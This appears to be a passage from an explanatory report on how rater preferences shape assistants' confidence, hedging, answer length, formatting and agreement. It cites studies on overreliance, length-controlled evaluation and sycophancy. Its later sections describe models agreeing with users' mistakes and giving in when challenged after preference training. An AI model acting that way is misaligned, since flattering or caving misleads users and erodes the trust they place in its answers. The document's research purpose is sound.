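In a second experiment, participants who never learned the true weights rated confident advisers as more credible whether or not the advice was right. They also moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for an unconfident one. Another group could buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy up to five times. They bought it 0.63 times on average when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident, so confidence also discouraged checking.

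A rater who compares two replies about a bus without seeing the timetable is like the group without feedback. The walker gets feedback at the bus stop. Experiments on witnesses suggest that such feedback changes people's minds. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. In later work on witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn how well it matches a witness's accuracy.

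This supports the override, because people who learn an adviser's record stop favouring misplaced confidence. But the advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiments were always right or always wrong, and most models are somewhere in between. In the table, confidence adds 0.33 points to an adviser's score when the adviser is right and subtracts 0.61 when the adviser is wrong. If people judged a mixed record by averaging, an adviser who was right more than about 65% of the time would do better by always sounding sure. For the group given free feedback in the second experiment, the threshold would be about 81%. A model that is right 70% of the time falls between these thresholds, so its users' ratings might not discourage overconfidence even if every user found out whether its answers were right.

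People also forgive some kinds of overconfidence. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence stated in words with confidence shown by manner, such as posture or tone of voice. After participants learned how badly the confident people had performed, they preferred cautious people to those who had stated their confidence. But they still preferred people who had only acted confident to cautious people, unless the manner was clearly tied to a claim that had proved false. The researchers attribute this to deniability, since nobody can tell whether a loud voice meant 70% or 95% certainty.

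A written reply has no posture, but brisk sentences without qualifiers may convey confidence in a similar way. An assistant that speaks aloud also has a tone of voice. If an assistant writes "The last bus leaves at 6:40" and is wrong, the user can't point to an explicit claim of 95% confidence. Developers may wait a long time for users to penalize a confident manner.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

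People might dislike advisers who seem unsure but not mind advice that admits uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

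Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception: participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". That is awkward for assistants, because "probably" is the shortest honest hedge. People may prefer a numerical probability.

People may like advice without acting on it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 more studies with 17,615 participants. Most participants predicted the results of upcoming games and then saw a forecast, which came from a statistical model in ten of the studies. Some saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points in an American football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast,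 with money at stake. In 11 of the 12 studies, those who saw the range followed the advice more, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that less reflective participants took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective participants tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the context suggested that the outcome was close to certain. An answer given with 70% confidence might therefore impress a reflective reader who asks about a football match but disappoint them if they ask about a bus time, which they may expect to be certain. The model could help by explaining its doubt, for instance by saying that the timetable is two years old.

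Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if it is lower on average. A model that gives a 90% probability for one bus and 50% for another could therefore gain credibility by being more informative. In this case raters' preferences are consistent with good calibration, so a developer doesn't need to override them.

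### What people do with a hedge

Raters' opinions of a hedge matter less than whether it leads users to check the right answers. Zhou and colleagues tested how wording affects reliance with a game in which an AI agent answered hard questions about capital cities. Players saw only the start of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers and relied on nearly 90% of the emphatic ones. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements, such as "The answer is", so an answer without a hedge conveys confidence whether or not the developer intended it.

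In three other versions of the game, each lasting 50 rounds, players saw the whole reply, learned whether it was right, and gained or lost a point if they relied on it. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers and was emphatic only about right ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. For another group, Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These players scored 76% in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later ones, although Marvin was perfectly calibrated by then. A third group, which saw Marvin hedge five right answers, scored 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

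Squared error penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but the players recovered only from underconfidence. Only 25 people were recruited for each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. They still give developers some reason to err toward underconfidence, especially with new users.

A hedge can also mean different things to different readers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar task with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. On average, participants relied on about 65% of strongly worded replies. In a separate test, about 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were wrong. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but this did little to reduce overreliance because participants were more likely to rely on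 a hedged reply in Japanese. A developer therefore has to calibrate the probability that readers infer from the model's words, and a direct translation of "I think" may convey a different probability.

### Putting hedges on the right answers

A hedge that makes people trust every answer less is of limited use, because it also leads them to reject good answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with ones that included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure". The hedges lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers.

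Poelitz and colleagues' study separates how a hedge is worded from where it is placed. A person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI that can see all the pieces picks one, places it and replies. The person can't see which piece it chose. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges, in which the AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time, and asked whether they would accept each move. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves to 57%.

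The researchers then used the answer key to add hedges to those descriptions, but only for wrong moves. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%, and people still accepted most of the right moves. For another group, the researchers placed the hedges where the AI was uncertain, which they measured by asking it how likely each piece was to be the intended one. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, not a statistically significant change, and acceptance of hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%.

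With about 42 people in each group, the study could have missed a real effect of the AI's own hedges, so the drop from 57% to 41% doesn't show that they were useless. The clearer problem is that the hedges carried almost no information about which moves to doubt. The AI hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The AI was GPT-4.1, which is now old. Training a model with such uninformative hedges to hedge more would override raters' preferences and benefit users little.

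A model can also answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. As with overriding a rater, the confidence it needs depends on how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is 70% confident should answer rather than stay silent. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, that model should withhold the answer or clearly mark it as doubtful.

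### Separating the tone from the probability

Much of what people like about confidence is compatible with an honest probability. These replies to the walker vary the two separately:

| | Conveys about 70% | Conveys 95% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tone | "Yes, 70%. My timetable is two years old." | "Yes. It runs every Sunday." |
| Timid tone | "I'm not sure, but I think it might." | "I could be wrong, but I'm almost certain it does." |

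A preference for a firm tone is usually a want, and the model can match it without harming the walker. The probability is a claim about the bus service, and preferring a higher number doesn't make the bus more likely to come. A developer can therefore match raters on tone and override them on probability. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that many people would be happy with the firm reply that conveys 70%.

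Small changes in wording alter how credible a statement seems. The title of one study, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), gives an example. A developer who changes wording for style should check whether readers' estimates of the probability have changed too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) handles confidence and style in separate stages. In the first stage, the model learns to attach a confidence score to each sentence it writes. It is rewarded mainly for scores that match how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The model also predicts how well its scores will match, and training gives extra weight to good answers for which that prediction is accurate. In the second stage, another language model rewrites the answer using the scores,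 a choice of hedges suited to each score, and the user's preferred style. A developer can change the style without repeating the first stage.

Human evaluators judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest earlier method in 96% of comparisons on average. But consistency can mislead, because a model that has seen only the old timetable may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked whether the bus runs. Liu and colleagues therefore also reward correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy, although these rewards need questions with known answers.

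### "Yes or no, no hedging"

Suppose the walker writes, "Does the last bus run on Sundays? Yes or no, no hedging." The model's best answer is still yes, with a 70% chance of being right.

A bare "Yes" follows the instruction. But players in Zhou and colleagues' game treated plain statements much like emphatic ones, so the walker may well take the answer as about 90% certain, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Refusing to answer because timetables change would be worse, since the model has useful information and the walker asked for it.

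The right reply depends on what the walker is trying to avoid. If they are tired of paragraphs about how services may vary, "Yes, 70%" is the short answer they want. It leaves out wording like "I'm not sure", which people mark down, and keeps the number, which they mostly don't mind. The number takes a second to read and could save the walker an $80 taxi fare, though a strict reader might still call it a hedge.

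If the walker only wants the model's best guess to settle a bet with a friend, they will understand "Yes" to mean "more likely than not", so the bare answer is accurate and adding a probability is unnecessary. The same is true for a quiz that accepts only yes-or-no answers. But if the chance were 52%, "toss-up" would be more honest than "Yes" for anyone who plans to act on the answer.

The hardest case is a walker who adds, "And don't give me a percentage." They have refused the information, and someone who favors deference would say the risk is theirs to take. But they may have refused because they assume the model has the current timetable. OpenAI's published rules let only an explicit instruction override the model's defaults on truthfulness. The walker's instruction is explicit about wording, but it doesn't make clear that they accept being misled.

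A soft paternalist would allow one interruption to find out whether the walker understands the risk. The model could reply, "Yes, but my timetable is two years old." If the walker says they know and still want one word, the model can give one-word answers to their later questions about buses. A bare "Yes" no longer misleads them about how good the model's information is. About three in ten of those answers will still be wrong, and the walker won't know which. The model could offer to add "check" to the answers it is least sure of and let the walker decide.

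This permission covers only risks that the walker can accept for themselves. Suppose the walker then asks whether a child in their group can safely take an adult's travel-sickness tablet, and demands "yes or no, no hedging". If the model is 70% sure, it should state its doubt and tell the walker to ask a pharmacist.

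## Length and formatting

A cook who asks an assistant how long to boil an egg might get the reply "Seven minutes" or "Seven minutes in boiling water for a soft yolk, then a minute in cold water so it stops cooking." The longer reply has nearly ten times as many words, and the extra ones are useful.

A rater may be comparing two replies about boiling eggs, one of which is longer because it mentions putting the eggs in cold water. If they pick the longer reply, they may like reading about cooking, which is a want. They may know that eggs keep cooking after they leave the pan, and judge that the cook needs the advice. Or they may know nothing about eggs and treat length as a cue that the writer knows more. These explanations are harder to separate for length than for confidence, because a model can change its tone and still say "70%", but it can't mention the cold water without making the reply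 longer.

### How much of the gain was length

Assistants became noticeably wordier when developers began training them on human feedback. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from the extra words by training a small Llama model on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack used upvotes on technical forums in place of comparisons. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse answers.

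The researchers grouped answers into narrow bands of length and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Answers in the same band are about equally long, so any improvement within a band must come from something other than length. They also trained a model without a reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
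| Average length before and after normal training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, rewarded for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| How often the longer answer was the preferred one in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

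Language models judged which answers won, and they may favour length themselves, but length alone didn't decide the wins. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although they were longer on average than the answers of the model trained for length. That model must have learned to write better answers as well as longer ones, perhaps because the penalty on drift discouraged it from repeating itself.

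Raters in the WebGPT data only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model then predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%, so the original model had learned little besides length. The same fix worked well on Stack, where the assistant's answers became shorter than the starting model's and beat those of the normally trained assistant 57% of the time.

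Models of that period also wrote longer text when aiming for higher quality. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues asked models to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. In about 98% of pairs, GPT-4o's higher-scoring summary was the longer one. People comparing summaries cared most about whether a summary kept the purpose and formality of the original.

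These results are a reason to distrust a reward model that favours length, but they don't show that the extra words were worthless. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative, and they count a useful extra sentence as a gain from length.

### Setting the length difference to zero

One response is to leave the answers alone and correct the score. In the AlpacaEval test, a model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. A language-model judge estimates the probability that each of the model's answers is better than the baseline's, and the average is the model's win rate. This rate was easy to inflate by asking the model for more detail. A version of GPT-4 won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

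Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. They first collect the judge's verdicts, along with the length of each answer. They then fit a regression, a formula that predicts the verdicts from several terms:

P(model wins) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

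The model term represents how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers. Its effect levels off, so the first hundred extra words matter more than the fifth hundred. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero, leave the other terms unchanged, and recalculate the probability of a win for each instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

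The correction narrowed GPT-4's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

But setting the length term to zero can remove too much. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them there is nothing to add, so its answers are as long and as good as the baseline's, and it wins half the time. On the other 50, the model adds something worthwhile, like the cold water for the egg, and wins 80% of the time. Its overall win rate is 65%.

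Leaving the instruction term aside, the regression fits these results perfectly with a model term of zero and a length term of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, on the questions with longer answers. Setting the length term to zero then gives a predicted win rate of 50% on every question, so the model gets no credit for the cold water. If the model had instead padded those 50 answers and the judge had preferred them for their length, the verdicts, lengths and corrected score could all have been the same. The regression has no measure of content that could distinguish the two cases.

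The correction can also reward answers for being too short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only some that did much better than the baseline at a similar length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the length-controlled score was 25.9%. An added safeguard lowered the score to 12.2%, which is still far too high when most of the answers had been cut to a word or two.

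### Desirability and information

A better correction would distinguish extra information from extra words. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

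The researchers tested the idea with GPT-4 as the judge. When they repeated an answer three times, adding length but no information, it lost to the original more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when the researchers asked for more detail, the detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. So GPT-4 favored answers with more information, at least when it was relevant.

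Hu and colleagues then had people vote on the same kinds of answers. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| What GPT-4 was told to write | People's votes | Judge | Judge with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was within about five points of the human votes in every row, while the length-controlled score was off by as much as 24 points. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers two to one, but the length-controlled score showed a tie.

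This doesn't contradict the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena. A score can rank 38 models in nearly the right order and still fail to predict how people react when one model writes more or less. Dubois and colleagues were measuring models, so they wanted a score that would change little when the prompt changed. A developer deciding how long answers should be needs to know what people think of the difference in length. Human votes provide only part of that information, since voters may also use length as a cue.

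Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, using five bands of 200 words. With this method, the judge's win rates came within about one point of people's. The method rewards an answer for using its length well, but it can't show whether the question needed an answer that long. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, the judge preferred a very long answer, while people preferred a shorter one.

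Fein and colleagues cite earlier findings that corrections for length often go too far, and they set a more limited goal. They want to stop length from making a wrong answer beat a right one, without requiring a reward model to treat all lengths alike. That is a good rule for school maths, but it gives less guidance on the egg example, where both replies are correct but one is more helpful.

A developer could also list in advance what a good answer must contain and give points for nothing else. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared documents in pairs, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against an expert's checklist, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time,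 and the scoring took more than twice as long. Lawyers who compare whole documents can give credit for useful analysis that the checklist's author didn't think of, but they can also fall back on cues such as length.

### What people say they want and what they reward

If the developer can't explain a preference for length from the answers alone, they can ask people about it. What people say they want (their stated preference) can conflict with what their choices imply (their revealed preference). For example, someone may ask for concise answers in an assistant's settings and then give the longest answer the highest rating.

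Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared stated and revealed preferences in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's answers be factual, helpful, safe, well written and creative, reflect their values, and cover several viewpoints. They then had about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

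Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were stand-ins for the priorities in the survey, such as the number of figures and names per 100 words for "factual" and similarity to the user's message for "helpful". The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers. They compared answers to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

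Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than competing answers scored 5.56 points higher, other things equal. The corresponding figures were 3.69 points for similarity to the user's message, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference. Together, the five features that the survey left out were associated with ratings at least as strongly as the seven stand-ins for people's stated priorities.

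Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of figures and names hardly affected that impression. An answer that is twice as long and equally dense contains twice as many facts, so participants may have been right that longer answers were more informative, rather than just using length as a cue, although nobody checked whether the facts were true.

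People's stated priorities barely predicted which text features they rewarded. Participants who cared more than others about an attribute gave the text feature standing in for it only 0.09 points more weight on average, which is within the margin of error of zero. When Chen and colleagues replaced these stand-ins with other participants' impressions of each model, the figure rose to 0.93. People who said they valued factual answers did favour models that others found factual. The first result was weak at least partly because counting figures and names is a poor way to measure what people mean by "factual".

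Concrete requests were more informative about length. In optional comments after each conversation, at least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers' automatic search missed most of the indirect requests. A person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length about 6.2 points less weight than someone who made no such requests, which is enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. Requests for shorter answers in earlier conversations alone also predicted a lower weight, by about 3.5 points, while people's relative priorities added nothing detectable.

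This supports taking requests for brevity at face value. Ratings as a whole favour length, but in these data the people who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. An assistant trained on everyone's ratings would therefore tend to write too much for them. Following their requests would correct that, and developers wouldn't have to guess whether these users secretly enjoy long answers.

The requests are weaker evidence about cause. People asked for shorter answers after seeing answers from particular models, some of which may have been rambling. Requests made in the same conversation as the ratings also had no detectable link with the weight on length, though a link would be expected if each request simply explained the ratings before it.

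### Learning one person's taste

An assistant could try to infer from each user's ratings how much detail they like, without waiting for a request. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much people favor longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people would rate shorter answers higher, other things equal.

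The weight given to length varied just as much between one person's conversations. Length counted for more when the user's message was long or the topic was controversial. With about six conversations per person, the researchers could hardly separate a lasting taste for length from the needs of each conversation. When they split each person's conversations in half and estimated that taste from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.02. Simulations showed that so little data would produce a correlation of only about 0.04 even if people differed as much as the model's estimates implied.

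Personal information did little to predict choices. A model that treated everyone the same put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information, which included people's requests in other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding demographic information made predictions worse. A better model that still treated everyone the same raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

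Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports a similar limit in much newer data. By June 2026, the project had collected 50,769 clear votes from people in Britain and the United States who had talked to two anonymous models. Its predictions of these votes levelled off at about 66% accuracy, and giving a language-model judge each person's past reasoning changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point.

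Prolific's results on length differ from PRISM's. If one answer was a standard deviation more verbose than the other, its odds of winning were multiplied by 0.96, so an even contest became about 49 to 51. The difference may come partly from the models. Half the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, and a length limit cut off about one in eight mid-sentence, so more words often meant a more complete answer. Prolific's participants praised some models for being thorough but complained about the same models' "walls of text". The measures also differ, since Chen and colleagues counted words and Prolific had a language model score verbosity. Still, a developer who corrects for the preference for longer answers found in 2023 may be correcting for a preference that today's raters no longer show.

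An assistant should therefore choose a length that suits the question and change it when the user asks. A request like "Shorter, please" takes a second to type and is better evidence of the length the user wants than ratings from six conversations. It is less clear how long the assistant should keep following the request. Someone who wants one line about cooking eggs may want several pages about a lease, so an assistant that remembers the request should treat it as a starting point and adjust the length to suit each question.

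### Lists and headings

Formatting is usually easier than length because a model can turn a paragraph into a list without adding or removing information. If readers want steps in a list because they find them easier to follow, the model can match that preference. Raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose the more structured answer nearly nine times in ten, and the PRISM ratings show the same preference.

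A list can lose the words that connect its items. Suppose a landlord may keep a deposit only if the tenant caused damage and the landlord reported it within a month. If a list headed "When the landlord can keep the deposit" just gives "damage by the tenant" and "report within a month", a reader can't tell whether one condition is enough. A rater may still prefer the list because it looks clearer. The developer should then train the model to keep the "and", even if that means writing a sentence instead of a list.

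The contractor may also get the answer in a different form from the user. Headings that look tidy on a contractor's monitor are a nuisance to someone who listens to the answer while driving.

### Two sentences about a medicine

A user with a headache writes, "How much paracetamol can I take? Two sentences, please." The model's answer has three parts: "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours. Doses should be at least four hours apart. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol and count toward the limit."

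The request is good evidence of the length the user wants, but not of whether they want the warning, because they may not know there is one. Dropping the last sentence would satisfy the request but leave some users at risk of an accidental overdose. In this case the model can fit the warning into the two sentences the user asked for: "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. Count any cold or flu remedies that contain paracetamol."

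Sometimes the warning won't fit, and the model has to weigh it against the request. Suppose a third sentence takes three seconds to read, and one reader in 1,000 would take a dangerous dose without it. A thousand readers would spend a total of 50 minutes reading it to prevent one overdose, which seems well worth it. A warning that the tablets taste bitter would take just as long to read and prevent nothing serious.

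Ratings are unlikely to reflect this difference. In the example, 999 readers in 1,000 didn't need the warning, and all of them asked for two sentences. Most raters would reasonably mark the answer down for ignoring the instruction, and so would a program that counts sentences. As with overconfidence, a rare disaster counts no more in a comparison than a small annoyance. A length penalty similarly lowers the score as much for a warning as for an equally long piece of padding. The developer should override the raters on the overdose warning and match them on the bitter taste.

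The exception should be narrow, because a model that adds a sentence to every medical answer has stopped following the instruction at all. The extra sentence should concern a serious risk that the user may well not know about, and the model should first try to fit it into the space allowed. Offering to explain "one important warning" saves little reading, since the offer is about as long as the warning. If the user replies that they know about cold remedies, the model should leave the warning out when they next ask about paracetamol.

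The user's preference counts for less when someone else will take the medicine, as with the child's travel-sickness tablet. Suppose a user wants a two-sentence text message telling their father how much he can take. He will see only the message, so the model should include the warning in it. If the user asks for a version without the warning, the model should explain what their father wouldn't be told.

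## Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts, or the quality of the user's work, don't warrant. An assistant is being sycophantic if it agrees with a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It isn't being sycophantic if it agrees with a user who says the capital is Canberra, however much that user enjoys the agreement.

Counting agreements is therefore a poor way to measure sycophancy. Suppose users are right about 80 claims in 100. An assistant that always tells the truth agrees 80 times. Another assistant also agrees 80 times, but it rejects 10 of the correct claims and endorses 10 of the 20 mistaken ones.

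### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gave early evidence that raters favour answers that match the user's views. The study used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and the researchers fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

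The formula accounted for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, and it did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. In a second experiment, limited to users who were wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. The workers could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

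This test was hard because the researchers had picked the most persuasive agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, but it was also lenient because the workers were judging someone else's mistake.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the same replies. It scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, but higher than an explained correction only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions. If people react at all similarly, a developer can make many corrections more popular by explaining them, which leaves fewer preferences to override.

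### Agreement with users who are right

Later work suggests that much of the preference for agreement is reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that considers whether the user is right. The grader is a language model that first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable (such as "My boss yelled at me today"). It also labels how open the user seems to criticism and how much harm mistaken agreement or objection could do. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules combine these labels, so that endorsing the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly disputing the claim that Canberra is the capital counts as inappropriate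 pushback.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. It flagged every answer they considered inappropriate agreement and 24 others, so its rates are probably somewhat too high.

The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human choices. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters compared answers on an open website. Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries and took part in a project on differences in values. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons where the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

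| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Margin, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

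Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these margins weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference is small overall, and it is often largest where agreement is appropriate.

The margins are small partly because so many pairs are tied. When exactly one of two answers contained inappropriate agreement, the figures imply that raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The answers also differed in other ways, so raters may have chosen the sycophantic one because it was clearer or more complete. Still, training on a 58% preference can give a model a much stronger tendency to agree inappropriately.

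Raters reacted more strongly to inappropriate pushback. When exactly one answer wrongly challenged the user, Chatbot Arena voters chose it only 26% of the time, and raters in the other two datasets chose it about 40% of the time. Some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a dislike of being wrongly contradicted, which a developer has no reason to override.

The results for moral claims are harder to explain away. When users made invalid claims about right and wrong or about other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own messages, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to themselves. But the datasets also differ in models,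 instructions and participants. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on about 100 could be off by about 14 points.

When Chatbot Arena's voters had made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. In the other two datasets, the more agreeable answer led in such cases, by 6.7 and 4.1 points.

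A flat penalty on agreement would therefore be a crude correction. Developers could instead check how raters respond to each type of claim and give less weight to comparisons that reward agreement with mistakes. This overrides fewer preferences, but someone has to decide which claims are mistaken, and for moral claims that decision is open to dispute.

### Sycophancy that no rater chose

A developer could remove every sycophantic choice from the preference data and still end up with a sycophantic model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answers with replies ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched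 to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training on preference pairs and 32% of the time afterward.

The pairs contained almost nothing that could teach sycophancy. About 6% of the chosen answers endorsed the user's stance, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the data appeared to discourage sycophancy.

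Blank and colleagues traced much of the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model wrote better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected. Training on such pairs makes a model more like the larger one and less like the smaller one, and this seems to include how it responds to pressure, even if no answer in the data shows a model giving in.

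Reversing the labels provides strong evidence for this explanation. Training only on these pairs, with the large model's answers as the chosen answers, gave the student a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Deleting the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, because the tendency was spread thinly across the data.

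No human rater made these choices. A rule picked the larger model's answer in some pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged many of the others. A developer who removes the resulting sycophancy, for example by pairing answers from models that are about equally likely to give in, therefore doesn't override any human rater's preference. The experiments covered only small student models and one kind of sycophancy, so larger models may learn it differently.

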